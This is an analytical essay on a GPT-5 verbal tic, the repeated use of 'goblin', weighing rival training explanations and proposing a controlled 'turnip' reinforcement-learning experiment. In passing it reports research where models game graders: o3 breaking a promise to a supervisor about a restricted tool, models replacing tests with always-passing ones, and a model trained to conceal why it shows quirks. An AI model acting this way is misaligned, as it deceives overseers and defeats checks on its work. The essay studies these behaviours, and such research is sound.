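*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports an attempt to reproduce the habit in late April 2026, around the day before OpenAI published its explanation. Five GPT-5 models answered several questions ten times each, both with no system prompt and with the one from Codex. The table shows how many of the ten answers mentioned a goblin.

| Question and system prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
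|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a creature that starts with G, none | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, Codex | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Favourite word that starts with G and ends with N, none | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| The same, Codex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What would you discuss about fantasy and adventure, none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, Codex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The author took this as evidence against an artefact of training on human feedback, because such an artefact should have shown up here. The author slightly favoured the explanation that goblins are a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

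The test provides very little support for that conclusion because it used so few answers. If a model mentions goblins in 0.1 per cent of its answers, there is a 1 per cent chance that a sample of ten will include a mention. Even if the rate is 10 per cent, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of the ten will. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 together gave 20 answers to the fantasy question without a system prompt, and none mentioned a goblin. Models that mention goblins in 0.5 per cent of their answers would produce the same result 90 per cent of the time, so it barely distinguishes a model with the habit from one without it.

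Repeating a question doesn't help much either. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times, so the repeats showed how consistent its answer was but added little else.

The questions are also a poor test of the habit, because choosing one word that starts with G is a different task from using a metaphor in the middle of an explanation. GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" most often in the test, but OpenAI's production figures show far more goblin mentions in GPT-5.4. The fantasy question allows a longer answer, but a goblin there would be part of the subject rather than a tic.

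The goblins that users complained about were quite different. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, pants2 reported three in four messages of one chat after the GPT-5.4 update, including "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". These were casual metaphors for nuisances in a continuing conversation. Ace Linguist also saw the creatures in casual chats but never in Codex, which they always addressed in an authoritative voice, and suspected that this voice was the reason. If a habit depends on register in this way, one user may see it often and another never, and a test with short, formal instructions will tend to miss it.

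The test doesn't support the coding persona explanation either. Across the three questions, 18 answers mentioned goblins without a system prompt, and only 4 did with the Codex prompt. But that prompt contains the ban on goblins, so the drop doesn't count against the explanation.

One result does look too large for chance. When asked whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" in all ten trials without a system prompt and "good" in all ten with the Codex prompt. A system prompt can evidently change a model's answers about goblins, but this has no clear connection to how often the model mentions them.

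### A reward for playfulness on every prompt

The LessWrong post also collected guesses about the cause. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that a model trying too hard to write well overuses a few tricks, and that some human raters must have liked goblin imagery. A later reply said he was right, but his guess doesn't involve the Nerdy personality. Raters who like lively metaphors could reward them on any prompt, so the style wouldn't need to transfer from one context to another.

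This is probably the most serious rival to OpenAI's account. A small preference shared by many raters would be enough, as Juzek and Ward's experiment with pairs of abstracts suggested. The GPT-5.1 launch also fits it well. OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant as warmer by default and said that it "often surprises people with its playfulness". GPT-5.1 Thinking also sounded livelier in an example that OpenAI gave to show that its explanations were clearer. Asked about two baseball statistics, GPT-5 began by promising a "clean, no-nonsense explainer", and GPT-5.1 Thinking began with "Nice, nerd stat time". OpenAI left the Nerdy option unchanged in that release. So when use of "goblin" first rose, by 175 per cent, the default manner had just become more playful. OpenAI hasn't said whether it was already using the Nerdy reward then.

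A whole model's style has changed before. Wu and colleagues describe OpenAI's retrospective on a 2025 update that made GPT-4o overly validating. OpenAI's standard evaluations and preference signals had missed the problem, and the company withdrew the update.

A general reward, which favours goblins by the same amount on every prompt, also accounts for OpenAI's training samples. The ideal solution under such a reward multiplies the odds of a goblin mention by the same factor on every prompt, so mentions should rise by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, as OpenAI observed. Transfer from the Nerdy prompt alone produces this pattern only if the model learns almost nothing specific to that prompt.

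OpenAI's audit found that the Nerdy signal stood out, but a much weaker preference could still matter if it applied to enough prompts. For example, 2.5 per cent of training prompts might be Nerdy, matching Nerdy's share of ChatGPT responses, and goblins might appear in 0.3 per cent of Nerdy answers and 0.1 per cent of others, the threefold gap estimated earlier for GPT-5.2. If both rewards favoured goblins equally, the default prompts together would push the word up 13 times as hard as the Nerdy prompts, so a general preference only a thirteenth as strong as the Nerdy one would contribute just as much. Once 7.8 per cent of Nerdy answers mentioned goblins, the Nerdy prompts would push almost twice as hard as the default prompts if the two preferences were equal. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the real mix of training prompts, and a larger share of Nerdy prompts would make its account more plausible.

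The production figures are the best evidence that a general reward isn't the whole explanation. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin use grew far more under Nerdy than under Default, and it fell under Efficient and Professional. A preference of equal strength on all prompts wouldn't produce these differences. A general reward may well have contributed to the first rise, and the Nerdy reward to most of the second. If OpenAI removed only the Nerdy reward and goblins still became more common on default prompts, transfer from Nerdy wouldn't be needed to explain that increase.

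### Shared fine-tuning data and other models' text

Fine-tuning examples that mention goblins could also have raised mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt at the same time, without the reward's effect spreading from one condition to the other. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao and colleagues showed that fine-tuning alone, with no reward for goblins, can produce the whole pattern. The system prompt for their goblin examples opened with the same sentence as OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and one reply to a user asking for the time in Perth included "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". The goblin mentions then spread to other prompts.

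OpenAI's search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data makes this a live possibility for that model. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI published no such search.

The timing of the rise would help distinguish this explanation from reward. Fine-tuning data should make the rate jump during the fine-tuning stage and then stay level, while a reward should make it rise gradually during reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported that mentions increased "over training" but didn't say which stages this included. If the increase came entirely during reinforcement learning, fine-tuning data can't have caused it directly, though the data could have raised the starting rate.

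The size of the rise in each condition is weaker evidence. If fine-tuning adds 0.2 percentage points everywhere, a default rate of 0.1 per cent triples while a Nerdy rate of 8 per cent hardly changes. That doesn't fit OpenAI's finding that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. But if fine-tuning acts mainly on weights that all prompts share, it could multiply both rates by a similar factor.

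The examples might also come from another company's model, or from web pages full of chatbot answers. Distillation does pass on style, so a model can pick up a tic that none of its own rewards favoured. If that happened, the other model should have had the habit first, and the two should overuse much the same family of words. No published evidence points to such a model for goblins. The plot described in Arena's message covered only GPT models, but this would be easy to check by making the same plot for other companies' models.

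Copying from OpenAI's own older models is more plausible, since GPT-4o already used "gremlin". But imitation alone tends to preserve how often a model uses a word, so it would help explain why "gremlin" survived from one generation to the next and not why it became so much more common. Users often attribute a model's odd wording to distillation. Wu and colleagues found such comments about DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and treated them as speculative, because public reports of a model's behaviour aren't enough to establish how its developer trained it.

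### Writing what graders seem to like

In the explanations so far, training makes a word more likely even if the model has no concept of a grader. A more capable model might instead learn that graders exist, form beliefs about what they like, and write to suit them. If it came to believe that graders like goblins, it could mention goblins wherever it expected someone to score its answer.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. The paper is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

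To measure it, the researchers have to change those beliefs and see whether the behaviour changes too. Putting a claim about the grader in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may disbelieve the claim or recognise a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code that the user would prefer. The researchers therefore fine-tune the model on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks that treat the claim as established fact.

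They make two copies of the model. One copy trains on documents in which graders reward *list comprehensions*, a compact way of building a list in the Python language, while another authority prefers ordinary loops. The second copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed. The authority may be the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation. The measure is

grader gap = share of answers with comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second copy

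If comprehensions appear in 70 per cent of the first copy's answers and 30 per cent of the second's, the gap is 40 percentage points. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains why one copy isn't enough. Reading about comprehensions might make them come to mind more easily, or the model might infer that users like whatever graders like. With two copies, the first effect raises both shares, so it cancels out in the gap. The second is addressed by giving users and graders conflicting preferences, so the model can't satisfy both.

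The researchers applied this to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. They tested three features of code, including the use of double quotation marks, on 14 coding evaluations. The average grader gap tended to grow from early to late stages, although the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little.

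The model's beliefs about graders also affected its honesty. In one task, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish the task without it.

| Stage of the o3 run | Broke the promise when graders reward finishing | Broke the promise when graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The method also gave the expected results on models with known tendencies. The researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to flatter the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, each version sided most strongly with the authority it had been trained to flatter. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

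Reinforcement learning can make even an arbitrary stylistic choice, such as which quotation marks to use, depend on a model's beliefs about graders. Nobody has tested whether mentions of goblins depend on such beliefs. The o3 stages had no safety training, whereas ChatGPT models have had it. Højmark and colleagues also stress that reward-seeking depends on context. A model might reason about graders during coding tasks that resemble its training but rely on simpler habits in ordinary chat.

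That makes grader-pleasing a poor explanation for the goblins in casual conversations, where nothing suggests a grader. It fits Codex better, and OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins there at once, but OpenAI published no figures for Codex. The explanation would fail if changing a model's beliefs about whether graders like goblins had no effect on how often it mentioned them. If the effect were large, grader-pleasing would be an alternative explanation of how the habit reached default prompts, but the model could still have learned what graders like from the Nerdy reward.

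### Predictions compared with OpenAI's evidence

In the table, a tick marks a prediction that fits OpenAI's published evidence, a cross marks one that conflicts with it, and a tilde marks one where the evidence is ambiguous. Cells are unmarked where OpenAI has published no relevant evidence. The last two columns are unmarked because OpenAI combined removing the reward with filtering the data and hasn't reported the result of either change alone. Retiring the Nerdy personality doesn't count as removing the reward, because it changed what users could select but not the existing model's weights.

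| Explanation | When mentions rise | Where they concentrate | Default prompts during training | Only the Nerdy reward removed | Only reused text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy reward, transfer and reuse | Once training uses the Nerdy reward | Nerdy first, then similar personalities ✓ | Rise along with Nerdy ✓ | Default rate falls | Next model's rate falls |
| Pretraining text and internet fashion | With newly pretrained models | Any casual or playful writing ~ | Little change ✗ | No change | No change |
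| Change in users or requests | With new settings or new users ~ | Wherever playful users gather ~ | No change on fixed prompts ✗ | No change | No change |
| Hidden instructions or a harness | When the instructions change | Only under those instructions ~ | No change without them ✗ | No change | No change |
| General reward for playfulness | When default answers become livelier ✓ | Similar growth under every personality ✗ | Rise in proportion with Nerdy ✓ | Little change | Little change |
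| Shared fine-tuning data | At the fine-tuning stage | Spread across personalities ~ | Jump, then level off ~ | No change if the data stay the same | Falls |
| Copying from another model | After the other model has the habit | Same contexts as in the other model | Jump when the copying happens ~ | No change | Falls if this includes the copied text |
| Pleasing graders | As reinforcement learning continues ~ | Wherever the model expects a grader | Rise if it expects the same taste there ~ | Falls if its beliefs about graders change | Little change |

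## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

OpenAI made both of its fixes to training at once, so telling the explanations apart requires an experiment that changes one part of training at a time. The experiment can use a smaller model than GPT-5, such as Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters that is small enough to train dozens of times.

### Choosing the word and the prompts

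The rewarded word should have no existing connection with the persona or with internet fashion. For the Sailor persona, "turnip" would work, but "barnacle" wouldn't, because models already associate it with the sea. "Goblin" is also unsuitable, because the web now contains many articles about chatbots and goblins. It would be better to list eight suitable words and reward one at random in each run. If "teapot" and "trombone" also become more common in a run that rewards "turnip", the model has probably become more fanciful in general. Subtracting the average change in the unrewarded words from the change in "turnip" leaves the part due to rewarding it. OpenAI and Apollo Research compared two copies of a model for a similar reason in their study of reward-seeking.

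The model also has to use the word occasionally before the reward starts, or there is nothing to amplify. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained open models on programming tasks with loopholes. Two GPT-OSS models never learned to exploit the loopholes when only earlier training documents described them, but both did once the prompt described them too. A short round of fine-tuning should therefore raise each of the eight words to about 1 per cent of answers under every system prompt. Teaching the words only under the Sailor prompt would build in the link that the experiment is supposed to test.

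Reinforcement learning then runs for 200 updates. Each update uses 32 questions, half with the Sailor prompt and half with no system prompt, and the model writes 16 answers to each. A program gives each answer one point if its last line is correct. An answer that contains "turnip" gets a bonus point, but only under the Sailor prompt. At the start, two or three of the 256 Sailor answers in each update will earn the bonus. A reward model would be riskier than a program, because it might favour or penalise turnips on default prompts.

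Both conditions should use the same questions. If the Sailor questions were about the sea and the default questions about tax, the model could learn to mention turnips whenever the topic is the sea. Similarly, in some of Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments, the questions that shared a wrong answer also shared their first number, so the network could recognise the group from a single token.

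After training, the experimenter asks 3,000 new questions under each of several prompts, such as a reworded Sailor prompt, a noir detective, "You are a helpful assistant", no system prompt, and a formal secretary. The experimenter can measure how far apart these prompts are with the method Zhao and colleagues used in their work on the persona hierarchy. They ran 10,000 web texts through a model under each prompt, averaged its internal activity at the last token, and calculated the cosine distance between the averages.

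They used this distance to predict how far a habit would spread. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits spread less when the training prompt was further from the model's default condition. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. A very unusual persona could therefore produce no turnips on default prompts even if a milder one would. It's worth running the study with two personas, one close to the default manner and one far from it.

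### The arms and what they isolate

The main design has six arms. The turnip bonus is either on or off, and each setting is combined with one of three conditions: no self-training, self-training with the system prompts kept, or self-training with the Sailor prompt removed. In the four self-training arms, each model answers 20,000 new questions, 2,000 of them under the Sailor prompt, and then trains on all its answers for one pass. Keeping every answer rules out selection as a further cause of growth.

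The design also includes three controls. One gives out the same number of bonuses as a normal run, but at random, without regard to turnips. If three of the 16 answers to a question earned the bonus in the normal run, three randomly chosen answers to that question earn it in the matching control run. Psychologists call this *yoking*, and Schulz (2026) applied it to language models in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*.

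In the main arms, all prompts share one LoRA adapter. Another control trains one adapter on Sailor prompts and a separate one on default prompts, so the bonus can't change the weights used for default answers. This control serves the same purpose as Li and colleagues' separate copies of their network.

The last control reuses answers with the Sailor prompt removed, but first replaces every Sailor answer that mentions turnips with one that doesn't. It leaves the default answers unchanged, because removing turnips from those too would train the model against the word and make a low rate hard to interpret.

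| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Bonus on or off, no reuse | Transfer from the Sailor reward to default prompts |
| Prompts kept or no reuse | Any strengthening from imitating its own answers |
| Sailor prompt removed or kept | The effect of lost prompts |
| Normal or random bonuses | Whether the reward has to follow the word |
| One adapter or two | Whether the effect passes through shared weights |
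| Filtered or unfiltered reuse | Whether the word itself carries the habit through the data |

Repeating the whole procedure independently with eight training seeds takes 32 reinforcement learning runs and 40 short fine-tuning runs, because each reuse arm starts from a finished reinforcement learning run.

### A worked set of results

Suppose the study produces these rates of "turnip" in answers with no system prompt, averaged over eight seeds. All the numbers are invented.

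| | No reuse | Prompts kept | Sailor prompt removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus off | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Bonus on | 2.2% | 2.3% | 6.4% |

With the bonus on, the word appears in 40 per cent of Sailor answers. In the three controls, the default rate is 1.1 per cent with random bonuses, 1.0 per cent with separate adapters, and 2.1 per cent with filtered reuse. The "bonus on" row is the point of comparison for all three.

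The no-reuse column shows that the Sailor reward caused transfer. The bonus raised the default rate by 1.2 percentage points, although no default answer ever earned it. Random bonuses had almost no effect, so the increase depends on rewarding the word and not just on giving extra points. The increase also disappears with separate adapters, so it must have passed through weights that both kinds of prompt share.

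Keeping the prompts during reuse made hardly any difference, as the theory of imitation predicts. Removing the Sailor prompt made a large one. To see whether anything besides lost prompts contributed, compare the result with simple averaging of the reused answers:

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2.2% ≈ 6.0%

The observed 6.4 per cent is close to this. The small excess would be evidence of further amplification only if it appeared consistently across seeds.

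The *interaction* is the extra effect of combining the bonus with reuse, beyond the sum of their separate effects:

(6.4 − 2.2) − (1.1 − 1.0) = 4.1 percentage points

Of the 5.4-point rise from 1.0 to 6.4 per cent, 1.2 points come from the bonus alone, 0.1 from reuse alone, and 4.1 from the interaction between the two. Suppose this interaction was 2.9, 5.0, 4.4, 3.1, 4.8, 3.6, 5.3 and 3.7 points in the eight seeds. The 95 per cent interval for the average then runs from 3.3 to 4.9 points, so the interaction is very unlikely to be due to chance.

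For the filtered arm, averaging predicts a rate of 0.9 × 2.2, or about 2.0 per cent, and the model reached 2.1. The remaining Sailor answers therefore passed on little or none of the habit, and a filter would be a good fix. A rate of 4 per cent would have suggested that the habit can spread through text that never contains the word.

In this invented case, OpenAI's account would be mostly right about the reward and its transfer. But the last step of its loop would need rewording, because the habit grew from the developers dropping the prompts, not from the model training on its own text. Removing the bonus would bring the default rate back to about 1 per cent, while keeping the prompts would leave it at 2.3 per cent.

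Other results would support different explanations. If random bonuses also raised the rate to 2.2 per cent, the word would be becoming more common for reasons unrelated to its reward. If the rate rose even with separate adapters, the default questions would probably contain some hint of the persona. If reuse with the prompts kept raised the rate from 2.2 to 4 per cent, self-training alone would be strengthening the habit, which averaging can't explain.

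The experimenter should decide in advance whether to measure the interaction in percentage points or as a ratio, because the two can give different answers. If reuse doubled every rate, from 1.0 to 2.0 per cent without the bonus and from 2.2 to 4.4 per cent with it, the interaction would be 1.2 points even though the relative effect was the same. In the worked example both measures show an interaction, because reuse with the prompt removed multiplies the rate by 2.9 with the bonus and by 1.1 without it.

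### Choices that can change the result

The number of training seeds matters more than the number of answers. By the sample-size formula given earlier, sampling error within a run is small at 3,000 answers per prompt. But runs can differ a great deal from one another, and sampling more answers from a single run doesn't reveal those differences. On one misconduct test, Golechha and colleagues found that the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved in 65 per cent of answers after training with one seed and 39 per cent with another.

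Each seed should therefore count as one observation, as each pair of models did in Schulz's tests. If the effect has the same direction in every seed, an exact sign-flip test gives a p-value of 2/2ⁿ for n seeds. That is 0.25 for three seeds, 0.03 for six and 0.008 for eight, so a study with three seeds can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 on this test. Each seed also needs its own preliminary fine-tuning, because otherwise all the runs share the chance features of a single starting model.

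A single measurement at the end of training can also mislead. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a model learned to write code with helper functions, a style that correlated with higher rewards at steps 3 to 5. By step 6 it was using that style even where doing so broke a rule about function names. The problem showed up in a separate count of naming errors but not in the total reward. The turnip study should save checkpoints at fixed intervals and measure use of the word at each one.

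The experimenter should also fix the stopping point beforehand, because choosing it after seeing the turnip rates would bias the result. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov sensibly discarded the end of one run because the model had started to produce random tokens. The learning rate should also be chosen by a rule set in advance. In every arm, Li and colleagues used the smallest learning rate whose final reward was within 0.001 of the best.

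A KL penalty could hide the effect entirely. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming tasks using a grader the model could cheat. With an ordinary KL penalty, the model never cheated under any test prompt, but it also gained little accuracy. The main turnip runs should leave the penalty out and add it later as a separate condition.

The experimenter should count the word in both the model's reasoning and its answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tracked verbal tics on new prompts during training. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent. In creative writing, nearly every story came to include the word "galactic". Although the reward applied only to the final response, the share of reasoning traces that named the forum the writing prompts came from rose from 1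 to 59 per cent.

For very rare words, log-probabilities are more sensitive than counts. The experimenter can take 1,000 passages from default answers, cut each one off just before the object of a comparison, as in "a flat battery is about as useful as a", and record the probability of "turnip" as the next word. A sample of a few thousand answers would probably miss a hundredfold increase in that probability, from one in a million to one in ten thousand. If the tokeniser splits the word into pieces, its log-probability is the sum of the pieces' log-probabilities. The experimenter also needs to add the probabilities of "turnip" and "turnips".

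A higher probability at that point doesn't guarantee more turnips, because the model may also begin fewer comparisons, as in the earlier example of sharpening.

A filter that removes "turnip" might also miss "turnips", the French "navet", or "a knobbly root vegetable". If the filtered arm still shows the habit, the experimenter should look for these variants before concluding that the habit passed through unrelated text. Counting "parsnip" and "radish" would show whether the model had replaced one vegetable with another.

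A default prompt may also contain more than it seems to. Zhao and colleagues note that Qwen3-4B receives no system text unless the developer supplies some, while Llama-3.1-8B receives a header with a date. A conversation that includes a Sailor answer isn't a default prompt, even if the system prompt has been removed. Sailor answers that begin with "Ahoy" also remain recognisable after the experimenter deletes the prompt that produced them, so the model might learn to mention turnips only after "Ahoy".

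Finally, the turnip study used one word and one model, which is a narrow basis for a general claim. *Story Imprinting* (2026), which studied how models absorb traits from fictional characters, repeated an experiment with pirate speech and Shakespearean English in place of the original behaviours. It also repeated other tests on GPT-4.1 instead of Kimi-K2.6. The behaviours were less common in GPT-4.1, but clear differences between the characters remained. The turnip study should also repeat its main comparison while training all the weights, because Nief and colleagues found that some hidden transfer depends on adapters.

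### The closest published experiments

As far as we know, nobody has published a replication of the goblin mechanism with reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues ran the closest test of the reuse half. They trained Qwen3-4B to imitate goblin answers in two stages, first with no system prompt and then with a persona prompt. The table shows how often the model mentioned goblins afterward.

| Training | Under the persona prompt | Average under other prompts |
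|---|---|---|
| No-prompt stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The two stages do interact. The persona stage alone put goblins in 0.4 per cent of answers under other prompts, but after the no-prompt stage it added 21.6 percentage points. However, as in the team's one-stage tests, every training example mentioned a goblin, and neither stage involved a reward.

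The same team's programming experiment is a closer match for the reward half. They trained the model under a system prompt that described an expert programmer, and the grader gave full marks to any solution that replaced its test with one that always passed.

| Test prompt | Cheating after training |
|---|---|
| Expert programmer (used in training) | 49.8% |
| No system prompt | 41.8% |
| "You are a helpful assistant." with format instructions | 54.7% |
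| Instruction not to cheat | 53.6% |

The untrained model never cheated in this way, so rewarding the behaviour under one system prompt made it about as common under others, even one that forbade it. But every programming problem named the function the model could replace, so the cue for cheating was present under all four prompts. A verbal tic has no such cue, and might be easier or harder to confine to one prompt.

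The team then added a penalty for changing the model's answers when it had no system prompt. Cheating fell to 0.2 per cent or less under all four prompts, while accuracy stayed about as high as after ordinary training. The same penalty would be a useful extra arm in the turnip study, since it limits changes to the model's default answers without penalising the word itself.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that the rewarded behaviour stayed much more confined to its training context. They rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and penalised it for answering the same requests in their original form. After 60 steps, the share of seriously harmful answers to new requests in mathematical form had risen from 8 to 82 per cent. The behaviour spread somewhat to requests rewritten as code, but barely to plain requests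 or to those framed as a scene in a story.

This resembles the proposed test at increasing distances, and it shows that reinforcement learning can produce a steep decline. But the penalty on plain requests trained the model to keep the behaviour out of them, whereas nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that training penalised goblins under default prompts. Khursheed and colleagues also acknowledge that the setting is quite artificial, because half of each training batch contained the mathematical trigger.

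They also tested whether character training beforehand would protect a model. Models trained to follow a written set of rules, including one against causing harm, reached 60 per cent after 60 steps and nearly caught up with the untreated model by step 120. The delay was about as long when the team repeated the character training without the rule against harm. Without this ablation, they could easily have attributed the delay to that rule.

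Schulz's yoked study is the best example of controlling for reward itself. Two identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B played a game in which they chose A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward for answering B and then A. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both then learned a similar game with new symbols, and Schulz measured how quickly they improved.

The copies whose rewards depended on their answers improved by 4.02 percentage points more than their yoked twins, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.76 to 5.16. The difference was positive in all eight pairs. It averaged 3.02 points when Schulz repeated the test from eight other starting models. Copies that received no rewards learned about as fast as the yoked twins, so random rewards did little harm.

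Another group of copies imitated the successful copies' answers without receiving their rewards. They kept 3.35 points of the 3.81-point advantage over the unrewarded copies. Much of the effect of reward on a model may therefore pass to another model through the first model's answers alone. The reuse arms of the turnip study would test this.

In a second experiment, both twins trained on identical answers, and only the assignment of the rewards differed. The copies whose rewards followed one answer pattern again learned faster, by 8.67 points, in all 16 pairs. Schulz measured the speed of later learning, not the spread of a style, so these results aren't direct evidence about goblins. They show that random rewards make a workable control, and that a fair comparison may require holding constant both the answers and the number of rewards.

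In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents about quirks that reward models supposedly favour, such as unnecessary decimal places and film recommendations. They then trained it to show many of these quirks, but removed every example involving five of them. Training on preference pairs made the model show even those five quirks more often. Imitating only the high-scoring answers generalised less well.

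The method of reuse may matter, and a fuller turnip study could compare fine-tuning against preference pairs. However, the documents had already taught the model that all these quirks belong together, and the experiment tested for spread to other quirks, not to other system prompts. The model and data are public, so other researchers can use them to try their own methods of tracing a habit.

### Testing a finished model

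A laboratory that discovers a verbal tic after training can't assign the rewarded word at random, but it can still test its explanation. It has four options, ordered here from strongest evidence to weakest: retrain without the suspected reward, remove data and repeat the fine-tuning, estimate which examples influenced the habit, or compare checkpoints in time order.

For the first of these, the laboratory returns to the last checkpoint before it introduced the reward and repeats the rest of the run without that reward. Golechha and colleagues did something similar when they repeated their training with the loopholes disabled. One of their control models drifted slightly towards misbehaviour anyway, so comparing the trained model only with its starting point would have exaggerated the effect of cheating.

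OpenAI could run this test in two ways. It could remove the Nerdy reward entirely, which would show whether the reward caused the goblins but would also remove the incentive to be playful. Or it could keep the reward and adjust its scores until answers with and without goblins score the same on average, which would show whether the higher scores for goblins were responsible. If goblins still spread under the adjusted reward, they probably spread as part of the playful style.

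Removing data means repeating only the fine-tuning, so it should usually take less compute. The laboratory fine-tunes one model without the creature-word examples and another without an equal number of randomly chosen examples on similar topics. A third could keep every creature-word example but restore the system prompt the model was given when writing it. If that lowers the default rate almost as much as deleting the examples, the loss of the prompts was the cause. This test can show that the reused text mattered for GPT-5.5, but not how the habit first arose.

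If retraining takes too much compute, the laboratory can estimate each training example's *influence* instead. To do this, it calculates the gradient similarity from the drift equation between the example and "goblin" in default answers, then adds up the values over the saved checkpoints. It can use these totals to rank the examples that may be responsible.

The calculation assumes that small changes in the weights have roughly linear effects. Schulz tested a related approximation by predicting how much faster the rewarded copies would learn each of four targets. The predictions ranged from 3.08 to 5.39 points and the results from 3.27 to 5.39. The predictions were close, but the test covered only 32 small updates of a small model. The approximation could be much worse in a full training run, so influence estimates are best used to choose which data to remove in a proper test.

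Comparing checkpoints is the easiest method if the laboratory has saved them. It can rule out any cause that began after the habit did. But if mentions of goblins increased just after the Nerdy reward began, anything else that changed at the same time would explain the increase equally well. OpenAI's published comparison of mention rates during training is evidence of this kind.

Zhao and colleagues replaced parts of a fine-tuned model's internal activity with the corresponding activity from before fine-tuning. When goblins appeared only under one persona, replacing the activity at the system prompt greatly reduced them. When they appeared under many prompts, replacing the activity at the tokens that open the assistant's reply had the larger effect. A laboratory could use this method to check how widely a habit has spread, but not to find out which reward or dataset produced it.

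Asking the model is even less reliable. Before further training, Sheshadri and colleagues' model attributed its unnecessary decimals to reward models when questioned. After they trained it to conceal this, it almost never gave that explanation, although the quirks remained as common as before. In the original auditing game, all three teams with access to the model and its training data identified its hidden objective by finding the small part of the data that described the quirks.
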